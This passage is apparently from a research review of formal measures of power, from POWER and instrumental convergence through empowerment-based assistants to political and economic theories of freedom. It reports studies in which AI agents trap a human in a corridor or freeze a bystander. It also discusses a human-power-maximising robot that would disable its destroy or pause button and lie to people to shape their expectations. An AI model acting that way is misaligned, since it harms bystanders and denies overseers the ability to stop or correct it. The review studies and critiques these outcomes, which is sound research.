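In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also separates what is useful to an agent from what the agent will pursue regardless of the consequences. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few of them would rob a bank to get it.

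Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic, and proves that agents with unknown goals tend to choose a position that offers everything another position offers and more. But he also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict their choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome is certain to avoid it in A, but avoids it with probability 5/6 in B. An agent that only wants one outcome gets it with probability 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B. Which position gives more power therefore depends on D, even if D treats all four outcomes alike. Nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about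 almost any outcome almost for certain, is an exception because it would attract agents with most goals.

### The best reply to what others do

These results concern one agent, so they do not show whether its gain is anyone else's loss. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Tarsney gives a case where it does not. Some friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they disagreed and refused to give way, one friend could be sure of getting mushrooms only if nobody else could prevent it.

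Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, extends the definition to Bayesian games. In such a game, each player i receives a type tᵢ that determines their reward function. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is, and all players act at once. A strategy σᵢ gives the player's action, or random mix of actions, for each type. Let uᵢ(a, tᵢ; σ₋ᵢ) be the reward that player i expects from action a, given their own type and the strategies σ₋ᵢ of everyone else. Then

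POWERᵢ(σ) = E[maxₐ uᵢ(a, tᵢ; σ₋ᵢ)]

where the average runs over the player's possible types. A player's POWER is thus the best they could do, on average, given how the others play. Their own strategy has no effect on it. Someone working on a team project has the most POWER if their colleagues carry out their every wish, and the least if their colleagues sabotage whatever they try to do.

Stavrianos's main result covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. The players' POWER then adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing their strategy alone. The proof takes three steps:

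1. For every type, a player's best action earns at least as much as the strategy they are following. Averaged over types, this means POWERᵢ(σ) ≥ E[rᵢ], where rᵢ is the reward the player receives.
2. Add up these inequalities for all the players. The rewards always sum to c, so Σ POWERᵢ(σ) ≥ Σ E[rᵢ] = c.
3. No player's POWER is below their expected reward, so the two sums are equal only if every player's POWER equals their expected reward. Every player is then already responding as well as possible for every type that can occur, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

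A coin game illustrates the result. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the choices match and loses a point to the second if they differ, so c is 0. If both always choose heads, the first player's best possible reward is 1. The second player could also get 1 by switching to tails, so the two players' POWER adds up to 2. If both choose at random with equal probability, neither can expect more than 0, and the total is 0.

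As players get better, they make fewer mistakes for one another to exploit, so their total POWER shrinks towards c. Stavrianos calls this tendency power-scarcity. One commenter found the theorem obvious, since better play in such a game limits what opponents can achieve. Turner replied that it had not been obvious in advance, and that he had first expected the total to be constant whatever the players did.

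POWER need not be scarce when players have the same goals. Stavrianos suspects that if all players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals what they would have if everyone else did as they wished. That cannot be true for every set of strategies. Suppose two friends each get 10 if they meet at an Italian restaurant, 5 if they meet at a Thai one and 0 if they miss each other. If both plan to go to the Thai restaurant, neither can get more than 5 by changing plans alone, although both would get 10 at the Italian one.

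Turner acknowledges that the definition also leaves out the advantage of committing first. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose swerving alone costs 1 point, making the other driver swerve earns 1, and a crash costs both drivers 10. Against someone who plans to drive straight, a driver's best option is to swerve, so the driver's POWER is −1. After tearing off the steering wheel, the driver can only go straight, which is worth −10 against the same plan. But if the opponent sees this and swerves, the driver gets 1. The driver has controlled someone else's choice by giving up an option, yet the driver's power would fall under a measure that holds the opponent's strategy fixed.

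### A human and a faster learner

A game can have several Nash equilibria, and a player's POWER may be different in each. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoid having to choose between them by assuming that an AI learns much faster than a human, so that from its point of view the human is standing still. They calculate POWER for both in four steps:

1. Draw a reward function R_H for the human and R_A for the AI from a joint distribution, which determines how closely their goals are related.
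2. Train the human while the AI only acts at random, as if nobody had built it yet. This produces the human's policy, π_H.
3. Freeze π_H and train the AI to do as well as it can against it. This produces the AI's policy, π_A.
4. Let both follow their policies from each state, and average the results over many pairs of reward functions.

The formulas are

POWER_H(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

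POWER_A(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_A(s | π_H, π_A) − R_A(s)]

where V_H and V_A are the discounted rewards that the human and the AI can expect from state s. The formulas look symmetrical, but the policies in them are not. The AI's policy is the best reply to the human's, while the human's policy is the best reply to an AI that moves at random. POWER_H therefore measures how well a person's old habits serve them in a world that now contains a capable AI. Stavrianos's definition would instead credit the person with the best reply they could make, so POWER_H gives a lower figure for anyone who could have adapted.

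Harris and simonsdsuo first applied these definitions to a three-by-three grid. The human and the AI each occupy one of the nine cells, which makes 81 joint states. At each step, each can move or stay put. They can share a cell and pass through each other, so neither can block the other.

When the human and the AI have identical goals, they always receive the same reward, so their POWER is the same in every state. Both have more POWER when either is near the centre, because the centre is close to every cell. The human even gains more from the AI's freedom of movement than from their own. The human's POWER is 0.914 when the human is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and 0.921 when the positions are reversed.

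When the human's and the AI's goals are independent, the correlation between their POWER across the 81 states is about −0.5. The human now has the most POWER when they are in the centre and the AI is in a corner. The AI has the most when it is in the centre, and the human's position hardly affects the AI's POWER. The researchers call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", because unrelated goals are enough to put the two in conflict over which positions are valuable. They also gave the pair identical goals in some draws and independent goals in the rest. The correlation between their rewards had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation between their POWER rose to zero, although that threshold depends on how the goals are mixed.

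The AI can reduce the human's reward even though the two never touch, because rewards belong to joint states. A random reward function gives the human preferences about where the AI stands as well as where they stand themselves, and the AI goes where it likes. If each cared only about their own cell, the AI's movements could not affect the human's reward, and the correlation on this grid would be zero. The experiment therefore shows a conflict between agents that both care about the whole shared world, and people who simply want different things for themselves might not be in conflict.

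Harris and simonsdsuo then moved to a maze of 31 cells, again with independent goals, and tried a rule that the two could not occupy the same cell. The table gives the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's:

| Planning | Can share a cell | Cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lose options when they stand next to each other, but it increased conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI's POWER was highest in states from which it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's POWER in those states was low. The advantage of blocking the corridor appeared rather suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9. The AI probably benefits because its rewards depend on where the human is, so holding the human in place gives it more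 control over the joint state. POWER can thus reflect control over another agent's movements.

### Limiting what one agent can do to another

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure one agent's power over another directly and train agents to limit it. They want teams that keep working when a member fails, comes under an attacker's control or acquires different incentives. They define agent j's power over agent i as the reward that i would lose if j spent one step doing whatever was worst for i:

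power of j over i = Uᵢ(j acts as usual) − min Uᵢ(j takes action a)

The minimum is over j's possible actions, and Uᵢ is the total reward i can expect from then on, with everyone following their usual policies after that step. Unlike POWER, this measure uses i's actual reward function rather than averaging over others. It also doesn't depend on how many actions j can choose from. If every action reduces i's reward by the same 10 points, j has no power over i.

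The measure compares against j's usual behaviour, so it covers only the ability to make things worse. By this definition, a supplier who has already cut off all deliveries has no power over a customer, however much the customer would gain if deliveries resumed.

Each agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it, where λ sets how much reward it will give up for safety. In a small example, a risky action earns 3 points, or nothing if the other player attacks. A defensive action earns 2 points whatever happens. The risky action exposes the agent to a loss of 3 points, so it is worth 3 − 3λ, and the agent prefers the defensive action when λ is above 1/3.

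Because these payoffs depend on the strategies themselves, Nash's theorem does not directly guarantee an equilibrium. Li and Dennis prove that one exists for every λ by constructing an ordinary game in which a hostile player sometimes takes over a teammate for one step. They also apply the penalty in every state, not just at the start. Otherwise, an agent whose teammate had just failed would stop protecting itself against further failures.

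The idea was tested in a kitchen based on *Overcooked*. One agent can fetch only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. There is a shared pot nearby and a private pot for each agent further away. The pair can make nine soups if one agent uses the shared pot, but the other could then ruin a soup by dropping in the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight. Training on the penalty with λ at 0.25 reduced the agents' task reward from 105 to 94. The measured power over one agent fell from 217 to 86, and over the other from 204 to 77.

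In another version, mixing the ingredients causes an explosion that subtracts 100,000 points. Agents trained only on the task left themselves exposed to average losses of about 140,000 and 242,000, summed over an episode. With a tiny penalty, both figures fell below 140, and the task reward again fell by about a tenth.

### Goals that stay fixed

In all these models, one agent can affect what another does or gets, but cannot change what the other wants. For example, a teammate can spoil the soup, an opponent can exploit a bad strategy, and an AI can shut a human in a corridor.

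POWER averages over reward functions, but this does not account for changing preferences, because it evaluates each reward function separately, as if the agent would keep it forever. In a Bayesian game, the players receive their types before anyone acts, so no strategy can alter those types. In the grid experiments, the human's reward function and policy are both fixed before the AI starts training, so the AI can trap the human but cannot persuade them of anything. Li and Dennis name changed incentives as a danger, but they represent an agent with new incentives as one that takes a hostile action while its reward function stays the same. Tarsney explicitly assumes that the agents are certain their utilities will not change. None of these models represents a recommender that gains clicks by changing its users' tastes.

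## Measures of human power that do not rely on current goals

A designer who cannot decide which of a person's changing preferences to serve can instead protect the person's ability to pursue any of them. An AI system built this way estimates how much the person could bring about, rather than what they want now, and tries to preserve or increase it. POWER is one such measure, but researchers who want AI systems to help people have mostly used two others: empowerment, which is defined without reference to goals, and a newer measure defined over many possible goals.

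### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a quantity that any animal or robot could use to tell good situations from bad ones. They noticed that sugar is good for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person for much the same reason: each brings more options. Counting the available actions isn't enough to measure this, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

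They therefore treat an agent's actions as messages that travel through the world to the agent's own sensors. The capacity of a channel is the most information that the received signal can carry about the sent one, whatever mix of signals the sender uses. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's next n actions to what it senses n steps later:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the sequence of actions, S is the later sensor reading, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other on average. The maximum is over the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions.

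Suppose a drinks machine has two buttons, one for tea and one for coffee, and both always work. If someone presses each button half the time, you can tell from the drink which button they pressed. That answers one yes-or-no question, so their empowerment is 1 bit. With four reliable buttons for four different drinks, it is 2 bits, and with k such buttons it is log₂ k bits. If both buttons on the two-button machine dispense tea, empowerment is 0. If the tea and coffee buttons each give the wrong drink a tenth of the time, it is about 0.53 bits.

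Empowerment does not measure whether an option is useful. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an animal that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash did the animal no good.

### Assistants and bystanders

An assistant can increase a person's empowerment without guessing their goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tried this with real users. Its assistant removes obstacles instead of taking the person to a particular goal, and it did not outperform an assistant that knew the goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses "effective empowerment", the information that a person's actual choices carry about the future, which can be less than the most their choices could carry. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*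 (2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant. It uses a language model's uncertainty about what comes next to find the points where the programmer has a real decision to make, and the assistant helps the programmer reach them.

These assistants serve one person at a time. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. In their simulations, a user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere once they reach it. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then estimated the bystander's effective empowerment three steps ahead throughout an episode, and compared it with the figure for an assistant that acts at random. Any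 drop counted as disempowerment. The table shows how often it occurred in 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant:

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

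The percentages measure how common the losses were, not how large. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that goal-inferring assistants froze the bystander most because its movements interfered with the inferred goal. The other assistants assumed that the bystander moves at random when they calculated the user's options, so they had less to gain from freezing it.

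The comparison with a random assistant affects these results. In another layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner and the assistant leaves the box in place. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, even though the bystander would have been just as stuck with no assistant at all. The estimates may also miss some losses of power. They assume that everyone, including the assistant, moves at random for the next three steps, so they measure the position the assistant has left the bystander in. They would therefore understate how much an assistant standing guard in a doorway obstructs the bystander.

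Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 new layouts. The new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone has to decide how much of the user's success to give up, and weighting the two people's empowerment equally is only one option.

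### Influence over things that nobody wants

More empowerment can leave a person worse off even when there is no bystander. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot decides which of two sets of controls will work.

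The first set is a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which makes 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, possible courses of events and an empowerment of 9 bits. The second set lets the person reach whichever of four goals they have, at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 courses of events and an empowerment of about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore activate the switches, and the person will be unable to reach any goal. Adding more switches increases the difference in empowerment without limit.

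The example is artificial, but the mismatch it shows is common. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies, so most of the changes a person could make to the world don't matter to that person.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people get what they intended. If a technician secretly swaps the labels on the drinks machine, each button still determines the drink, so empowerment is still 1 bit. But anyone who trusts the labels gets the wrong drink every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for "goal revelation", the information that events carry about which goal a person was pursuing. In their example, an interface that delivers the intended result 90% of the time and one that never delivers it both score 0.9 bits.

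### Counting the goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put goals back into the measure without estimating which one a person currently has, because people's goals change and the same behaviour can fit many goals. Their theory paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives a revised version of the measure from axioms.

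A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The person's capability C(s, g) is 1 if the present state s is already in g, and 0 if everything has ended without reaching g. Otherwise

C(s, g) = γ E[C(s′, g)]

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The average assumes that the person acts as someone with goal g would. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. When γ is 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

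The axioms for C require, among other things, that it be zero exactly when the goal is unreachable, and that it depend only on the capabilities the person might have at the next step. Several formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Four requirements lead to this form:

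- Every goal counts alike, unreachable goals add nothing, and the effect of improving one goal does not depend on the others. Power must then be an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal.
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Each term must therefore grow faster and faster as C rises.
- Delaying everything equally doesn't change which of two situations gives more power. With the previous requirement, this makes each term proportional to C^ζ, with ζ above 1.
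- Power over two unrelated situations adds up, which requires the logarithm.

Heitzig and Potham favour setting ζ to 2. A choice between two certain outcomes then gives log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, gives log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits. For k goals that the person can attain at once and with certainty, the result is log₂ k, the same as empowerment. The two measures give different results for the switchboard, because individual power is higher with the controls that reach the goals.

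The preference for reliability has a drawback when nobody knows which goal a person has. Suppose a robot can either guarantee one of two goals and rule out the other, or give the person an even chance of attaining whichever they pursue. If the person is equally likely to have either goal, they succeed half the time either way. With ζ at 2, the guarantee scores 0 bits and the even chances score −1, so the robot prefers to rule out one goal.

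Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal, so these environments contained no useless switches. The rank correlation between empowerment and individual power was still only 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Dividing power between people and over time

Yang and colleagues' joint objective counts a bit of empowerment the same whoever has it. Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people who have less. Their measure of a population's present power is

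P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(s))

where the sum runs over people and ξ, which is above 0, sets how strongly the measure resists inequality. When ξ is 1, two people with 2 bits each have a P of 1. If one has 1 bit and the other has 3, P falls to about 0.68.

This form follows from axioms taken largely from welfare economics, such as that transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement. Under a less common axiom, adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged, so a population cannot score well just because it has a few very powerful people.

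The formula strongly protects a person's last bit of power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so P is 0. If one loses that bit, P is negative however much the other gains. When ξ is 1, the gains of two other people can still outweigh the loss if each goes from two reliable options to more than four. Raising ξ to 2 protects the last bit against the gains of up to three people. Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

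To cover the future, they combine the values of P along each possible course of events and then across all of them:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηP(sₜ)))^ρ]

Here γᵣ is the robot's own discount factor. A higher η favours steady power over power that fluctuates over time, and a higher ρ favours certainty. The robot chooses actions with a higher L more often, but does not always choose the highest. Heitzig and Potham want this because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and an AI that fully maximized the measure might sacrifice them.

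### What such an AI would do

A robot that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Individual power can fall when a menu gets too long, because people make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham assume that someone choosing among k options, each leading to a different goal, picks the one they want with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliably they choose. Power is then log₂ k plus ζ times the logarithm of this probability. It peaks when e^β + k − 1 equals ζk, which gives

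k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

When β and ζ are both 2, the best menu has about six options:

| Options | Chance of picking the one they want | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 6.64 |

A more reliable chooser (β = 3) should get about 19 options. The calculation treats every mistake as a complete failure, so someone who wanted one pasta dish and ordered a similar one counts as having missed their goal. This often makes long menus look worse than they are.

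Allowing for human mistakes also leads the robot to ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, the person's capability for either of two goals is about 0.89 when the robot obeys at once. Asking once raises it to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay. The robot would also make binding promises about its behaviour, since people plan better when they know how it will respond.

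In a small simulation from 2025, a locked door separates a person from most of a grid. In all five training runs, a robot that didn't know where the person wanted to go learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. So the objective can produce useful help, although opening the door in this grid is good for almost any goal.

Other predictions are less reassuring. The robot would usually let people pause it, but it would often disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it thought they relied on it heavily enough, it might disable the pause button too. It could also gain more power than the people it serves, for example through research that only it understands. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as measured. This defence assumes that the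 measure is right, but people may most need to stop the robot when the measure is wrong.

### The model of the person

Every capability depends on a prediction of how a person would act if they had a particular goal. The robot makes this prediction for each possible goal while keeping its own policy the same. It has no variable for the goal the person actually holds.

The 2025 version models people as acting partly from habit and partly from imperfect planning that uses their beliefs about what others will do. It also assumes that people expect the robot to take the worst action it has not promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham adopt this assumption to give the robot a reason to make promises, not because it is realistic.

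People do not know the robot's policy, but the prediction can depend on the robot's past actions, because the state can record them and the model includes how people adapt to them. The robot can therefore change someone's capabilities by changing how they would act. If it teaches them to cook, they become more likely to succeed at any goal that involves a meal. If it always cooks for them, they may do well only while it keeps working. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if it might break down, so that it has a reason to limit this dependence.

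Errors in the model can look like gains in power. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which the robot relies on a convenient but inaccurate model of people. The choice of goals to list can also distort the robot's behavior. If the list has one entry for getting medical care and twenty for pizzas with different toppings, a robot could score better by protecting the pizzas. Heitzig and Potham consider making every possible state a goal, which removes the hand-written list but is open to Thorstad's objection about how finely a model divides the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot could exploit the choice of goals, and do not regard empowerment, goal revelation or individual power as a safe objective by itself.

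*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* rejects averaging over possible reward functions, arguing that a person has one utility function. It measures loss of power by comparing what the person could have attained at the start with what they actually attain. This avoids counting options the person doesn't care about, but it requires knowing their initial preferences and keeps those as the standard. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot weights possible goals by how likely the person is to have them, and updates the weights as it learns. The robot would then have to track changing preferences again, but errors in its estimates would matter less if it kept some weight on every goal.

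Beliefs about other people create a different problem. Suppose two neighbours would each help repair a shared road if they expected the other to help, but both are pessimistic. If a robot falsely tells each of them that the other has already agreed, they repair the road, both can reach more places, and their measured power rises. Heitzig and Potham concede that their robot might manipulate people's expectations of one another in this way when accurate beliefs would lead to worse results. They propose penalising the gap between what people believe about others and what the robot predicts. This would discourage such lies, but it covers only beliefs about how other people will behave.

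They also say they did not study people's capability to influence one another's goals and power, meaning how far one person can affect what another is able to attain. An employer who can dismiss a worker at any time has influence over that worker even without ever doing so. In the formulas, this influence counts only through what the model predicts the two will do. If the model predicts that the worker will always obey and the employer will never need to act, the worker's capabilities may look secure for every goal that obedience doesn't obstruct.

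## How political theory and economics have counted freedom and influence

Power is hard to observe when nobody needs to use it, as with an employer whose workers always obey. Political scientists argued over such cases from the 1950s to the 1970s, and their debate produced a list of what a full measure of power would have to cover. Economists and voting theorists asked narrower questions, such as how much freedom a set of options gives or how much influence one voter has, and could prove more about the answers.

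### Three dimensions of power

Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, compares two people giving orders to traffic. One stands on a street corner and "commands" American drivers to keep to the right, which they would do anyway. The other is a police officer who turns cars left or right at a junction where most would have gone straight on. Only the officer has power, because A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to ...". The amount of power is a difference between two probabilities:

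M = P(B responds | A acts) − P(B responds | A does not act)

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1%, M is 0. If a threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99%, M is 0.98. M can also be negative, for example if a son goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn.

Dahl doubted that anyone could combine such figures into one score. For example, he could get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon examination, and the local police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He saw no valid way to say whether he or the police had more power, because the two cases differed in the response, the number of people and the change in probability.

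The formula doesn't require a conflict, and the response could even be a change of taste. In practice, Dahl and his allies looked for power in decisions that people openly disagreed about. For *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, Dahl counted how often each participant got a proposal adopted or blocked someone else's.

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this method misses the power of people who never need to fight. Dahl had concluded that a citizens' commission in New Haven had almost no power because it had not vetoed any of the mayor's proposals. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose. They argued that people also exercise power when they uphold values and procedural rules that keep certain issues from coming up.

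Even then, an observer could look for people with grievances that never reached the agenda. Lukes, in *Power*, a short book from 1974 that he later expanded, argued that people may have no grievances because somebody has shaped what they want. He called getting others to have the desires one wants them to have "the supreme exercise of power". In the preface to a new edition, which the magazine Circus Bazaar published, he describes the three dimensions as overt, covert and hidden:

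| Dimension | What the powerful do | What an observer can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | Win open conflicts | Who prevails when people disagree |
| Covert | Keep issues off the agenda | Grievances that never become issues |
| Hidden | Shape what people want | A gap between people's wants and their real interests |

The last entry in the table is the most disputed. The political scientist Nelson Polsby had already complained that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to a group can dismiss any disagreement from its members as false consciousness. Lukes answered that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. Testing them requires some idea of what people would have wanted without the influence. Designers of recommender systems face the same baseline problem.

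Lukes originally said that A exercises power over B by affecting B in a way contrary to B's interests. He later called this definition a mistake, because people can have power without using it and can use it to advance someone's interests. Under his later definition, a person who leads a friend to a lifelong love of opera may have exercised power. Lukes attributes social power to human agents, individual or collective, and not to machines or algorithms, so he would presumably attribute a recommender's influence to the company that runs it.

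### Counting the options on a menu

Economists have compared the freedom offered by different opportunity sets, which are menus from which a person may choose one item. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
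- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that a transitive ranking satisfies all three only if it gives menus with more options more freedom and menus with the same number of options equal freedom.

The proof works by swapping options one at a time. By the first axiom, {tea} and {juice} offer equal freedom. Adding coffee to both makes {tea, coffee} equal to {juice, coffee}. Since {coffee} and {milk} are also equal, adding juice to both makes {juice, coffee} equal to {juice, milk}, so {tea, coffee} is equal to {juice, milk}. Repeating such swaps shows that any two menus of the same length offer equal freedom.

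The argument for menus of different lengths starts from the second axiom, under which {tea, coffee} offers more freedom than {coffee}. Adding milk to both shows that {tea, coffee, milk} offers more than {coffee, milk}. The same method works for menus of any length, so an extra option always adds freedom. Removing options from a longer menu until it is the same length as a shorter one makes the two equal in freedom. Putting the options back then adds freedom, so the longer menu offers more.

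Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend counting options, which they called a "naive principle". According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they regarded their theorem as a kind of impossibility result, a sign that at least one axiom had to be dropped. In their own counterexample, {train} and {blue car} offer equal freedom under the axioms, so adding a red car to both makes {train, red car} equal to {blue car, red car}. But most people would say that a train and a car offer more choice than two cars of different colours. Thorstad's objection to counting states is similar, since a modeller can add options by drawing finer distinctions.

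Van Hees showed that an obvious repair, giving more credit to options that differ from those already on the menu, can lead to contradictions. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three or four weeks, and a new option's distance from a menu is its distance from the nearest item on it. Two rules seem reasonable. If two menus offer equal freedom, a new option adds more to the menu it is further from. If one menu offers more freedom and the new option is at least as far from it as from the other, that menu still offers more freedom after the option is added to both.

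The menus {1} and {4} offer equal freedom because neither offers a choice. A three-week holiday is further from one week than from four, so adding it to both menus makes {1, 3} offer more freedom than {3, 4}. A two-week holiday is one week away from both of these new menus, so adding it keeps their order, and {1, 2, 3} offers more than {2, 3, 4}. But adding the two-week holiday first makes {2, 4} offer more than {1, 2}, and adding the three-week holiday next makes {2, 3, 4} offer more than {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the first result. Van Hees tried several other ways of measuring distance from a menu, and each led to an impossibility result.

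### Bringing preferences back in

Other economists concluded that the real fault was ignoring what people might want. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), Kreps considers someone who chooses a menu now and an item from it later, without knowing what their tastes will be then. Such a person never prefers a shorter version of a menu to the full one. They may also prefer two menus combined to either menu alone, which would make no sense if they already knew which item they would choose.

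Kreps proved that, with one further condition, such a person behaves as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued a menu by the best item it offers for each. The further condition is that an addition that doesn't improve a menu doesn't improve a longer version of it either. If pₛ is the weight on taste s and uₛ(x) is the value of item x to someone with that taste, the value of menu A is

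V(A) = Σₛ pₛ max uₛ(x)

where the maximum is over the items in A. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want to drive or to read on the way. A car is worth 1 to someone who wants to drive and 0 to someone who wants to read, and a train is worth the reverse. Two cars are then worth 0.5, while a train and a car are worth 1. The second car adds nothing because the traveller will never care about its colour.

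POWER has the same form, since it averages the best an agent could do over many reward functions. Unlike POWER, Kreps's model lets a person's tastes change between choosing the menu and choosing an item from it, but the choice of menu doesn't affect which tastes they end up with.

Kreps's model also does not allow anyone to want fewer options, as people do when they set binding limits on their own screen time. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the model to cover such cases. For example, a dieter who expects to be tempted might prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that also serves cake. The paper also enriched the set of choices, which made it possible to prove uniqueness results that Kreps's model could not provide.

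Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, instead consider the preferences that a reasonable person might have. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) describes one of the resulting rules, which counts only the options on a menu that at least one reasonable preference would rank best. Under this rule, a car without brakes adds nothing to the count if the menu also includes a sound car.

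The rule handles bad options better than duplicates. If every reasonable person is indifferent between a blue car and a red one, the two tie for best whenever someone wants a car, so both count. A blue car and a red car therefore score 2, the same as a train and a red car. Kreps's formula avoids this by adding up the value of the best item for each taste instead of counting the best items.

There is a further difficulty, which Barberà and colleagues attribute to Jones and Sugden. Suppose every reasonable person prefers a sound car to one without brakes. Three principles then seem plausible:

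- Neither car on its own offers any choice, so the two single-car menus are equal.
- Adding the sound car to the dangerous one increases freedom, because a reasonable person would prefer it.
- Adding the dangerous car to the sound one doesn't, because no reasonable person would choose it.

Both cars together must therefore offer more freedom than the dangerous car alone but the same freedom as the sound car alone, even though the two single-car menus offer equal freedom. Pattanaik and Xu's rule avoids this contradiction by giving up the second principle. By this count, a person whose only car has no brakes gains no freedom when offered a sound one. Robert Sugden has defended a similar conclusion, arguing that an obviously superior option can leave less need for judgement. That is a reason to value difficult choices, but it seems to explain poorly what the driver has gained.

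Somebody also has to decide which preferences are reasonable. Barberà and colleagues note that the list could instead contain the preferences that people in a society actually have. A change in public taste could then change how much freedom everyone has, even if their menus stayed the same. For Van Hees, preferences help determine how valuable someone's freedom is, but not how much of it they have.

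### Becoming freer by wanting less

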